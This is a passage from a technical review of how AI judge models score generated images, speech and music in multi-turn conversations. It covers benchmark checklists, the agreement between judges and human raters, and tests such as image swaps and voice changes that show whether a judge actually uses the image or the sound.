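A checklist covers only what its writer thought of, which is its main weakness. Five auditors with doctoral-level training examined 2,962 MDMR-Bench questions from 100 cases and found 37, or 1.25%, that were wrong, ambiguous or impossible to answer. That error rate is very low, but the audit checked only existing questions, so a list without a question about the white paw could still pass with no errors. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are poorly suited to creativity, artistic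 preference and cultural nuance.

### IMUG-Bench from start to finish

IMUG-Bench combines a checklist with graded scores. It has 3,113 conversations of two to six turns each, with 12,034 turns in total. Its 97 tasks range from changing someone's clothes to chemistry experiments and paper folding. At each turn, the model under test must either generate an image or answer a multiple-choice question.

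Meng and colleagues first wrote templates for each task, with blanks to fill in. Each template contains the user's messages, a fixed set of evaluation points for each picture, and a note of which earlier turns each later turn depends on. Language models and VLMs filled in the blanks, and two people reviewed the results.

The judge is a large Qwen3-VL model that reasons before it answers. It receives the latest request, the evaluation points, the newly generated picture, and any earlier images from the turns marked as relevant, but not the text of earlier turns. If the user asked for watercolours in the second turn, the judge can only get this from an evaluation point or infer it from an earlier picture.

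The judge gives each point a whole number from 0 to 5:

- 5: flawless
- 4: clearly satisfied, with small flaws that don't matter
- 3: right in general, but visibly inaccurate
- 2: only some of the required features are there
- 1: mostly wrong, but with some resemblance to what was required
- 0: nothing in common with the requirement

This scale works for a requirement that can be partly met, such as a pose, but it is awkward for one that is either met or not, such as a white paw. The paper defines 0 as "no relevant output or a completely wrong result", which could include a cat with four grey paws. But the prompt's examples of a 0 are random noise and solid blocks of colour, which suggests that a well-drawn cat with the wrong paws should get a 1 or a 2.

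Suppose the judge chooses the 2. With invented evaluation points, the picture of the cat might score as follows.

| Evaluation point | Score |
|---|---|
| The scene is a harbour quay at night | 5 |
| The picture is a watercolour | 4 |
| The cat has exactly one white paw | 2 |
| The cat is otherwise the same as in earlier pictures | 5 |

With scores s₁ to s_N on N points, the score for the turn is

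A judge's N scores can be combined into a single score, S = (s₁ + … + s_N) / 5N. For example, scores of 5, 4, 2 and 5 give S = (5 + 4 + 2 + 5) / (5 × 4) = 16 / 20 = 0.80.

A picture with a 4 on every point would also get 0.80, even though it meets every requirement with small flaws and this one fails the requirement the user stated most explicitly in the first turn. On a list of N points, a point with score s lowers the result by (5 − s) / (5N), so each failure counts less on a longer list. The paw lowers the result by 0.15 on a list of four points and would lower it by only 0.06 on a list of ten.

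Averaging over turns and conversations makes a missed detail from an earlier turn even harder to detect. A generator that missed one such detail in every picture but did everything else perfectly would average 0.85, as could a generator with slight flaws everywhere. Two measures based on the scores for individual points would reveal the difference: a separate average for points about earlier turns, and the share of pictures with any point scored below 3.

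### How closely these judges match people

To test their judge, Meng and colleagues had two people rate outputs from five models. These were the two closed models, GPT-5 Image Mini and Nano Banana, and the open models with the highest, middle and lowest overall scores. For each model, they drew one conversation at random from every task. The mean Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.804.

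Including both good and poor models was sensible, because a judge might be reliable for only one group. Meng and colleagues also calculated each correlation within a single model and class of task. This is a stricter test than pooling all the models and tasks, since a judge can get a decent pooled correlation just by recognising that one model is much better than another.

But only half of the correlations behind the 0.804 are for pictures. The other half are for multiple-choice questions about the model's own earlier pictures, where the judge works out the correct answer. The correlations for these questions average 0.86, while those for pictures average 0.75. The picture correlations range from 0.66 for GPT-5 Image Mini to 0.88 for UniWorld-V1, both on tasks about cause and effect.

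For YANAMI, four expert annotators rated 100 instances from each of three models, and the correlations between their ratings and the judge's were all above 0.80. The models were Nano Banana 2 (which scored 81 overall on the benchmark), Emu3.5 (67) and a version of BAGEL that Wang and colleagues had trained on their own data (78). The weakest models on the benchmark scored about 40, so the check covers only good and fairly good generators, and the judge might do better or worse on very poor images.

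The human check for MDMR-Bench is the largest of these, with 5,924 yes-or-no decisions about 800 pictures from four generators. Five annotators answered each question without knowing which generator had made the picture, and the majority answer counted. Zheng and colleagues used this check to compare four judges.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.3% | 0.642 |
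| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 0.618 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 84.9% | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 0.472 |

They chose Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest kappa. Its agreement rate and kappa imply that chance agreement was about 59%, roughly what two raters would reach if each answered "yes" to 71% of the questions. Its 85% agreement is clearly better than chance, but the judge still contradicted the majority on about 870 decisions. If such errors were independent, it would answer ten questions about a picture without a mistake only about 20% of the time. A generator's average over hundreds of pictures can still be much more reliable than the list of faults for one picture.

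On most subjects, the four judges also agreed with one another substantially more when they answered checklists than when they gave numerical scores. That is a good reason to prefer checklists, although judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

These percentages and correlations can't be ranked against each other, because they measure different things on different tasks. None of them measures whether a checklist leaves out something important to the user. The MDMR-Bench annotators answered the same questions as the judges, so annotators and judges could agree perfectly about a picture even if the questions missed what the user cared about most. To find such omissions, someone has to read the conversation and look at the picture before seeing the checklist.

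## Whether the judge uses the image

Even a complete checklist is of little use if the judge answers it without relying on the picture. If the generator usually gets the cat's white paw right, a judge that always says the paw is white will still agree with people most of the time. Its single scores can look just as plausible, because a 4 is a good guess for most pictures from a good generator.

When a judge gives a high score to a cat with four grey paws, there are three possible explanations:

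- It misses the detail. Asked directly how many paws are white, it answers "one".
- It gives the detail no weight. It answers "none" when asked, but the score is the same as for a correct picture.
- It weighs the detail differently from people. The score drops, but by much less than people's scores do.

The remedies differ. A judge that misses the paw may need a sharper image or better vision, while one that gives the paw no weight may only need a different prompt. (A judge that receives a caption instead of the picture can't use the picture at all.)

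### Judges that do almost as well without the image

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested judges of text about images, not of generated images. Each judge read a question about an image and two written answers, then picked the better answer. Without the image, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the image never added more than about 4 percentage points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B scored a point higher without it on one benchmark.

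To find out what the judges relied on instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read only the text of each pair of answers and pick the more informative one, meaning the one with more explanation, facts, context or examples. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer.

When GPT-4o judged with access to the image, it agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues call this 59-point difference informativeness bias. The difference was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs, so a judge that always chose that answer would have agreed with them slightly more often than GPT-4o did.

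Poor vision doesn't fully explain why a judge prefers an answer that conflicts with the image. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer says the image doesn't show the name, while the other gives a name and claims that the name appears on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, yet when asked the question directly, it correctly replies that the image doesn't reveal the name. This suggests that the judge can recognise the conflict but gives it too little weight.

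Length explains part of the bias, because informative answers are often longer. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers without adding information, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Labelling mistakes may also inflate the measured bias. People seldom preferred the less informative answer, so mistaken labels probably make up a larger share of those pairs. Zou and colleagues found many such mistakes in the benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing. This should help, but it makes the results depend partly on their judgment.

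The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct both answers against the image, removing unsupported claims, and merge them into one reference text. The judge then compares the original answers with this text. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points, and its overall agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. The largest reduction in bias was 17 points, for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison for one open model.

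A lot of bias remains. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o agreed with people on only 45.3% of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Sometimes the reference text still contains a false claim, and sometimes it is correct but the judge still picks the wrong answer.

BIRCH doesn't transfer directly to generated images, since there are no written answers to correct. But a chatbot often sends a message with its picture, such as "Here is your grey cat with its one white paw". A judge that reads this message might give credit for a white paw that isn't in the picture, so leaving the message out of the judge's input is safer.

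### Changing the judge's inputs

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) also studies judges of written answers about images. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after a change to the question, the image or both. Five of the nine changes remove or contradict something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four don't affect the quality of the answer, so the score should stay the same.

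If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, the measure for the first five is the average of

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1),

which is the actual fall as a share of the largest possible fall. It leaves out answers that already had a 1. A drop from 9 to 5 gives 4/8 = 0.5. For the other four, the measure is the average of

1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y),

so a change from 9 to 8 gives 0.875. An ideal judge would score 1 on the second measure and close to 1 on the first. The table shows the average over all the judges, along with two judges that behaved very differently.

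| Change | Score should | Average | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image replaces the image | fall | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Question removed | fall | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Black image and no question | fall | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated question | fall | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated image | fall | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Caption of the image added to the question | stay | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
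| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | stay | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Harmless visual changes to the image | stay | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Question or its keywords written on the image | stay | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.1 lowered its scores as far as they could go when given an unrelated question, but by only 30% of the possible amount when given an unrelated image. Most judges were also much better at checking an answer against the question than against the image. But Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 usually caught the unrelated image, so the weakness is avoidable for VLMs. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

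The black-image results are harder to interpret, because a judge that can't check an answer might score it leniently. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges reply "N/A". The judges did so for 6.5% to 26% of samples, and their overall results changed little. However, the averages exclude those samples, even though declining to score an answer without its image is arguably the right response. This problem doesn't arise when the judge scores a generated image, because the black image is then the output itself and fails a request for, say, a picture of a cat.

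Better prompts help somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told judges to inspect the question, image and answer separately before scoring, the average result over the nine changes rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but barely changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained for judging. For judging edited images, *MJ1* (2026) reports a gain of 3.8 percentage points from prompting the judge to make a fixed series of checks.

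### Evidence from drawn and generated images

The closest evidence on generated images is in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, by Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026). They generated images from prompts and then edited each one to add an error, such as a ball of the wrong colour, a shadow pointing towards the light or a misspelt shop sign. Human annotators checked that each error was subtle but should lower the score. They tested four judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

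In some settings, the judges missed more than half of the errors, and they did worse on generated images than on text about images. They were more reliable when they compared the correct and faulty versions side by side. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its written reasons but didn't reflect it in its score. Each of these images had a single prompt, and judges could overlook details from a long conversation even more easily.

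Other failures look more like poor vision. *FineGRAIN* (2025) found that VLMs fail at many of the same things as image generators, though generally less often. For example, the best VLMs were fairly good at noticing a wrong number of objects, while the best generator couldn't reliably draw the right number.

#### Drawings on images

In *SketchVLM*, Collins, Bolton and colleagues (2026) had models draw on existing images, for example to trace a route through a maze or the path of a falling ball. Three people and a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the drawings from 1 to 5 using the same instructions. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.84 between people and 0.51 between people and the judge. Collins and colleagues note that the judge can miss subtle errors, particularly paths that cut through walls.

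The judge agreed less with people when a maze's proposed route was impossible (0.40 to 0.44) than when it was possible (0.53 to 0.63). But people also agreed less with one another on the impossible routes, perhaps because the instructions allowed a drawing to cross a wall if the proposed route did. One of the two falling-ball tests is stronger evidence against the judge, because people agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.89 but with the judge at 0.41 to 0.46.

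The judge was also too harsh on some drawings, which missed errors can't explain. People gave GPT-5's drawings an average of 3.70 and those of Nano Banana Pro, an image-editing model, 3.08. The judge gave them 2.26 and 2.60, reversing their order.

#### Overall ratings and separate qualities

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated images overall and on six separate qualities. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's and a kappa of 0.18. College students' ratings of some of the same images had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 with the researchers'. The paper's description of VLMs' overall ratings as well aligned with people's therefore seems generous.

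GPT-4o was best at judging whether the requested objects were present (0.50) and worse at judging aesthetics (0.38) and style (0.34). Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested four qualities separately, using images made for the test.

| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the body anatomically possible? | 78% | 52% | 52% |
| Is the object in the stated direction? | 99% | 75% | 71% |
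| Is the image in the stated style? | 79% | 62% | 60% |
| Aesthetic rating (correlation) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Random guessing would score 50% on anatomy. The VLMs often marked energetic but normal poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. When asked to state the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles but their verdicts didn't improve, so they seem to have trouble drawing conclusions from what they see. The aesthetic result is weaker evidence because the reference ratings came from another model. All these VLMs are from 2024 and far behind current ones, so their scores aren't a good estimate of how a new judge would perform.

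People and VLMs can also weigh qualities differently. In the study, people's overall ratings correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the requested objects, while Claude's overall ratings did correlate strongly with the presence of those objects. This is a flaw when predicting which picture people like, but it could be an advantage when judging fit, since a lovely picture without the cat doesn't fit a story about the cat.

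Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, found that VLM judges frequently preferred a typical-looking image that contradicted the prompt to a correct but less typical one. People's judgments followed the prompt more closely. The same bias might favor a cat with four matching paws over a less typical cat with one white paw.

### An image-swap test for conversations

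Anyone with conversations and generated pictures can test whether a judge uses the pictures. The test starts with pictures that fit well and replaces each picture being judged with a blank image, a picture from another conversation, and a copy with one fact changed, such as a white paw painted grey. The conversation and the judge's prompt stay the same. A copy with an irrelevant edit, such as slightly brighter street lamps, serves as a control in case the judge reacts to traces of editing.

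The numbers below are invented. They are average scores from 1 to 5 over 100 conversations.

| Picture shown | Score should | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | be high | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Irrelevant edit | stay the same | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Blank | fall to 1 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| From another conversation | fall to about 1 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
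| One fact changed | fall about as much as people's | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Judge A scores almost entirely from the text. Judge B detects whether there is a picture, but the picture's content has little effect on its score. Judge C clearly uses the picture, since it rejects one from another conversation, but its score hardly changes when the paw is wrong.

To find out why, the researcher can ask judge C in a separate request how many of the cat's paws are white. The test should include both the original and the edited pictures, because a judge that always answers "none" would be right about every edited one. If judge C is nearly always right, it detects the paw but gives it almost no weight. If it can't tell the two versions apart, it is missing the detail. If its average had fallen to 3.9, it would be giving the paw some weight, but much less than people do.

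This extra question guards against concluding that a judge ignores images just because its verdicts don't change when the images do. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) describe this mistake in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. They tested nine judges of written reasoning about images by editing each image so that a false claim in the text became true, then checking whether the verdict changed. On their two main datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. On a small set of 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision's verdicts showed no response to the edits, even though it had detected every planted error in the text when the image was unedited.

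Testing whether a judge uses the image requires both a blank image and a picture from another conversation, because judges can react differently to them. The four proprietary judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was the wrong image. Four general-purpose open models changed 24% of their verdicts with the blank image and 41% with the wrong one. A blank image mainly tests whether the judge detects that a picture is missing. *To See or To Please* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses random noise as an alternative to a black image. A random-noise test would be easy to add.

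When the replacement image comes from another conversation, that conversation should be clearly different, because a picture from another story about a grey cat in a harbour might deserve a 3. A person should also check that each edit changes the intended fact and nothing else important. Scores should be compared conversation by conversation, because an average can stay the same when half the scores rise and half fall. The same design works for sound, with silence or a recording from another conversation as the replacement.

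The researcher can also test whether the judge checks the picture against the whole conversation. One set of pictures changes a fact from the first turn, and another changes a fact from the latest message, using facts that people consider equally important. If the score falls only in the second set, the judge is using the picture but checking it only against the latest message.

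## Judging generated speech and music

A judge of speech can also overlook the output it is meant to evaluate if it judges the words and ignores the sound. Suppose a user, close to tears, tells a voice assistant that their cat has died, and the assistant replies "I'm so sorry to hear that" in the bright voice of a radio advert. A judge that considered only the words would miss that the delivery is badly wrong.

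Paralinguistic features of speech include tone, pitch, pace and laughter. They matter in the user's speech as well as the model's. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a sarcastic voice told Google's Gemini Audio, in Chinese, "Look at what you've done, truly 'perfect' isn't it?" The model answered that it was glad the user thought so. Tone is therefore a much more important part of fit in speech than in most pictures. Carrying over, another part of fit, includes keeping each character's voice the same.

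### Transcripts and recordings

A text model can judge speech from a transcript. This costs little to run and works well for checking whether a reply answers the question, but the transcript doesn't show that the user was crying or that the assistant sounded cheerful. Speech-recognition software can also guess a badly pronounced word from context, so the mispronunciation doesn't appear in the transcript.

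The other way is to give the recording to an audio-language model, which takes sound and text as input and answers in text. This judge has access to how the words are spoken, but it may still rely mostly on the words themselves.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, assessed meaning and delivery separately. Two spoken-dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, each answered 40 prompts about eight times per prompt. People rated the meaning of each reply from 1 to 5 using only the transcript, then rated the delivery using only the audio. Five judges also scored both qualities. The table shows each judge's average Spearman correlation with people's ratings across replies to the same prompt.

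| Judge | VITA-Audio: meaning | VITA-Audio: delivery | Kimi-Audio: meaning | Kimi-Audio: delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Every judge was much worse at ranking replies by delivery than by meaning. Correlations pooled over all replies can hide this, because they can be higher when a judge notices that some prompts led to worse-sounding replies than others. For Kimi-Audio, GPT-4o Audio's pooled correlation was 0.66 for delivery and 0.61 for meaning, so it seemed slightly better at delivery.

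Part of the gap may arise because replies to the same prompt were similar in delivery, which makes them harder to rank. People's delivery ratings varied much less within a prompt than their meaning ratings did (an average variance of 0.39 against 1.07 for VITA-Audio). The judges also differed in their average scores. Gemini 3 Flash rated VITA-Audio's delivery 0.5 points higher than people did on average, and Gemini 3 Pro rated it 1.1 points lower.

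Chen and colleagues wanted to use a judge's scores to train spoken-dialogue models. The scores for delivery were very noisy, so they used the judge's scores to train only the models' text output and trained the speech on example recordings instead.

The delivery score still combines clarity, fluency, pronunciation, pacing and emotional appropriateness, so it has the same weakness as a single score for fit.

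### A test in which only the voice changes

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, August 2026) tests more directly whether judges use the sound. Each item has two recordings of the same words in different emotional states, and two replies, each suited to one of the recordings. For example, a user might say "they've given my desk to someone else" in a surprised voice or a sad one. One reply shares the surprise and the other offers comfort. A valid judge should change which reply it prefers when the voice changes.

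In the pairwise test, the judge gets one recording and both replies, and picks the more suitable one. This is close to how researchers normally use such judges. Each sentence appears once with each emotion, so a judge that always prefers the same reply is right exactly half the time. A judge that uses only the words can't do better than chance.

In the matching test, the judge gets both recordings and both replies, and has to match each reply to its recording. Random guessing is again right 50% of the time. Nobody could use this test in practice, since a real user says something in only one way, but it shows whether the judge can use the difference between the voices at all.

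If a judge fails the pairwise test, it may have missed the emotion, or it may have detected the emotion without working out which reply suits it. Two further tests, called probes, separate these explanations:

- The perception probe plays the recording and asks which of two emotions the speaker has.
- The response-mapping probe gives the judge the transcript and the correct emotion in writing, then asks which reply is better.

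The short version of the test uses 189 sentences, which give 378 pairwise items. A speech generator produced the recordings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote replies that respond to the emotion without naming it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the eleven judges when the prompt told them to focus only on tone of voice.

| Judge | Pairwise | Matching | Perception | Response mapping |
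|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 76.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 96.6 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4 | 53.6 | 67.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.4 | 54.9 | 57.7 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| Voxtral Small | 53.2 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 48.7 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
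| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 47.9 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 57.4 | 84.7 |

Without the instruction about tone, every judge scored between 48% and 55% on the pairwise test.

GPT-4o's main weakness is perception. It usually identifies which reply suits a sad user, but it often fails to detect that the user is sad. The Gemini models do better on both probes but often fail to combine the two skills. Gemini 3 Pro picked the wrong reply on 26% of the items where it passed both probes. The true rate of failing to combine the skills may be lower, because each probe has only two options and some of those passes were probably lucky guesses.

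Miller and colleagues asked each judge to name the user's emotion, then gave it that answer in writing, along with the transcript and the two replies. This helped the Gemini models considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 60.1% to 78.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 65.3% to 74.3%, even though the emotions they named were sometimes wrong. GPT-4o rose only from 53.8% to 56.1%, as one would expect if it can't detect the emotion.

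People also found the short test hard, evidently because the emotion in a single sentence was often unclear. This weakens the test as evidence against the judges. Seven students scored between 54% and 72% on the pairwise version, and one of the researchers scored 100% on 25 items. The median over all eight people was 63%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's score.

#### When the mood changes partway through

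The longer version, which has 500 pairs of conversations of about ten turns each, is much clearer for people. In one pair, the user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. The user then asks about Chinese restaurants and hotels, and learns that guests disagree about how clean one hotel's bathrooms are. Both conversations end with the user saying "Okay, that's all I need for now" in a frazzled voice. In the first, the user has sounded frazzled since the restaurant search failed, so the right reply apologises for the failed search. In the second, the user sounded happy until the last message, so the right reply apologises for the unclear answer about the bathrooms.

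Five people scored between 88% and 94% on the pairwise version. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.5%, even though the judges were told, as the people were, to work out when the mood changed and why. The matching test was again easier for the Gemini models, with Gemini 3 Flash reaching 79.4%, while the other judges tested stayed near 50%.

Perception isn't the main problem here, at least for the best judges. Gemini 3 Pro identified the emotion correctly in 89% of the user's turns. But even when given all the correct emotions in writing, it chose the right reply only 70% of the time, so it often failed to connect the change in mood with its cause.

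Scoring replies separately worked no better. When five of the judges rated each reply on its own from 1 to 10, the better reply got the higher score only about half the time, counting ties as half. A researcher who saw only those scores could not tell that they were nearly random with respect to the user's mood.

Miller and colleagues checked several other explanations. Recordings by human actors gave a very similar pattern of successes and failures on the short test. Using a GPT model instead of Gemini to write the long conversations didn't change how the judges compared. People had seen a transcript on screen and the judges had not, but giving the judges one barely helped.

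A conversation with many turns doesn't always test whether a judge can follow the whole conversation. In an earlier version of the audit, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only the last turn. The scores were close because the last turn usually contained the important emotion. All eleven judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Agreement on clips and agreement on systems

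*DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark for acted speech that uses a newer judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its 1,038 scenes come from films, podcasts and other real recordings in Chinese and English. A generator produces speech from a script, which may include the setting, the characters and directions for each line. The judge compares the result with the original recording in both orders, without being told which is which. A generator's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins, with ties counting as half, so 50 means that it is level with the real recordings.

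A system that delivers individual lines well can still produce a poor scene. Qwen3-TTS, which generates each line separately, scored 60.6 for expressive delivery of individual Chinese lines but only 27.7 for immersion in the whole scene. MOSS-TTSD, which had no access to the directions, kept its characters' voices very consistent but scored 35.9 for expressiveness. Adding the overall setting raised SeedAudio's fluency across turns from 66.2 to 73.2 in Chinese and from 48.5 to 54.5 in English.

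SeedAudio also scored 75.7 for immersion in Chinese, well above the real recordings. It may really be that good, or the judge may give clean synthetic speech higher scores than speech recorded on a film set. Deciding between these explanations depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. Hu and colleagues compared the judge with each annotator, and also with the annotators' most common answer when at least two of them gave it.

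| What the judge compares | Agreement with individuals | Agreement with consensus | Cases with a consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the directions | 65.2% | 65.9% | 66 |
| Prosody and fluency of lines | 66.1% | 67.5% | 65 |
| Expressiveness of lines | 66.0% | 71.9% | 69 |
| Naturalness of the interaction | 73.1% | 81.6% | 38 |
| Fluency across turns | 69.3% | 77.3% | 44 |
| Immersion in the scene | 69.3% | 76.2% | 42 |

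These percentages are easy to overestimate because they include partial credit. The judge gets 1 point when it gives the same answer as a person, 0 when it has the opposite preference, and 0.5 when only one of them calls a tie. A judge that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%. If people called a tie in 30% of cases, it would get 65%, about the same as the real judge's score for following directions.

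The consensus figures are higher partly because they leave out cases where people couldn't agree, which are presumably the hardest. They also rest on few cases. With 38 cases, reversing one verdict changes the result by 2.6 points. So the judge seems to capture something about whole scenes, but its verdict on any particular line is weak evidence.

#### Why a perfect ranking proves little about one clip

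SpeechParaling-Bench reports results that look far better. It has 1,001 spoken requests in parallel Chinese and English versions. Depending on the request, a model must read a sentence in a given voice, change its voice partway through, or reply suitably to a user who is, say, laughing or sarcastic. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. To check the judge, people compared 416 pairs of answers. The Spearman correlation between the model rankings from the judge's verdicts and from people's verdicts was 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English.

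These correlations compare whole systems, and the benchmark ranks only five, so 0.90 means that two adjacent systems swapped places. A random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of being perfect, so the 1.00 is good evidence that the judge isn't guessing. But the English systems were easy to separate, with overall scores of 65, 49, 31, 16 and 14 out of 100.

A judge can rank generators correctly even if it often misjudges individual clips. Suppose generator A's clip is better than the baseline's on 70% of requests, and generator B's is better on 30%. A judge that picks the better clip only 60% of the time would give A a win rate of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, and B 46%. Over 1,000 requests, it would almost always rank A above B if its errors were independent.

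If the judge's errors consistently favour one generator, for example because it gives that generator's voice higher scores, adding more clips won't cancel them out. Even a judge that ranks generators perfectly shouldn't be used to pick the best of several replies or to flag the one that upset a user.

The judge in SpeechParaling-Bench also has an easier task than the judges in the August audit. It gets the words of the request and the relevant vocal features in writing, instead of the user's recording. If the user is sarcastic, the judge only has to decide whether the reply suits a sarcastic user, not detect the sarcasm itself. This makes sense when the benchmark's designers already know the user's tone, but the high correlations don't show that the same judge would work on recordings of real users, whose tone nobody has labelled.

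### Music

Music often has no words to transcribe, but a judge can still produce plausible scores without using the audio. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) reports an audit of five judges that includes a musical version of the image-swap test. The test replaces a clip with another made from the same prompt, then checks whether the judge's score follows experts' rating of the new clip or the old one. Since the prompt stays the same, only a judge that uses the sound can follow the new clip. Another test removes the audio, a sensible precaution because text-only models do well on some sets of music questions.

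To compare automatic measures with people's preferences, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, collected 15,000 judgments from 2,500 people, using 6,000 songs from twelve models. One common kind of measure compares the statistics of a large set of generated music with those of real music. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), this kind of measure correlates only weakly with human preference.

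All of this work concerns how good the music is or how well it matches a prompt. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether a judge can tell if generated music fits a conversation.

#### Judging music from its code

A model can judge music without receiving any sound. For the art project *The Goldborg Variations*, Najt (2026) gave language models a short piece written in Strudel, a programming language for music. In the main version, the piece was the eight-note bass line from Bach's Goldberg Variations. Each model was instructed to "Evolve this piece. Imbue it with your personality", and then repeated the process many times on its own output. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the danceability of the final pieces from 1 (purely ambient) to 10 (a steady dance beat).

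| Model that wrote the music | Pieces | Beats per minute | Average danceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 1–72 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 22–146 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 80–130 | 4.7 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 15 | 84–140 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 162–228 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 120–165 | 6.9 |

The judge almost certainly read the code instead of listening to the music. An earlier draft of *The Goldborg Variations* explains that Opus 4.5 classified pieces by features of their code, such as tempo, instruments and effects, after software had removed the comments. Opus 4.5 also cannot take sound as input, only text and images.

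A judge reading a piece's code can see the exact tempo and the drum pattern, so it can reasonably conclude that most of Claude's pieces are slower and less suited to dancing than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But it can't check how the piece sounds when played. In the earlier draft, a mistake in the instructions led models to misuse an effect, which made some pieces silent in the Strudel player. The automatic code checks missed this, and a judge reading the same code could have rated a silent piece as danceable.

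The ratings may also miss differences that are obvious to a listener. Najt found Opus 4.6 more discordant and sometimes more intense than Opus 4.5, and could tell their pieces apart by ear in 13 of 14 cases. Yet their average danceability ratings differed by only 0.6 points. Najt also described Grok's music as hardcore and maximalist, while the judge classified two of its seven pieces as ambient. One listener's opinion doesn't settle who was right, especially about genre, but it would be informative to compare the judge's ratings with those from people or an audio-language model that had heard the pieces.

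Even an accurate danceability score wouldn't measure fit. The models were free to write any kind of piece, so a score of 7 was no better than a 2. If the user had asked for music to fall asleep to, the piece that scored 2 would probably be better.

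## How reliable a single score is

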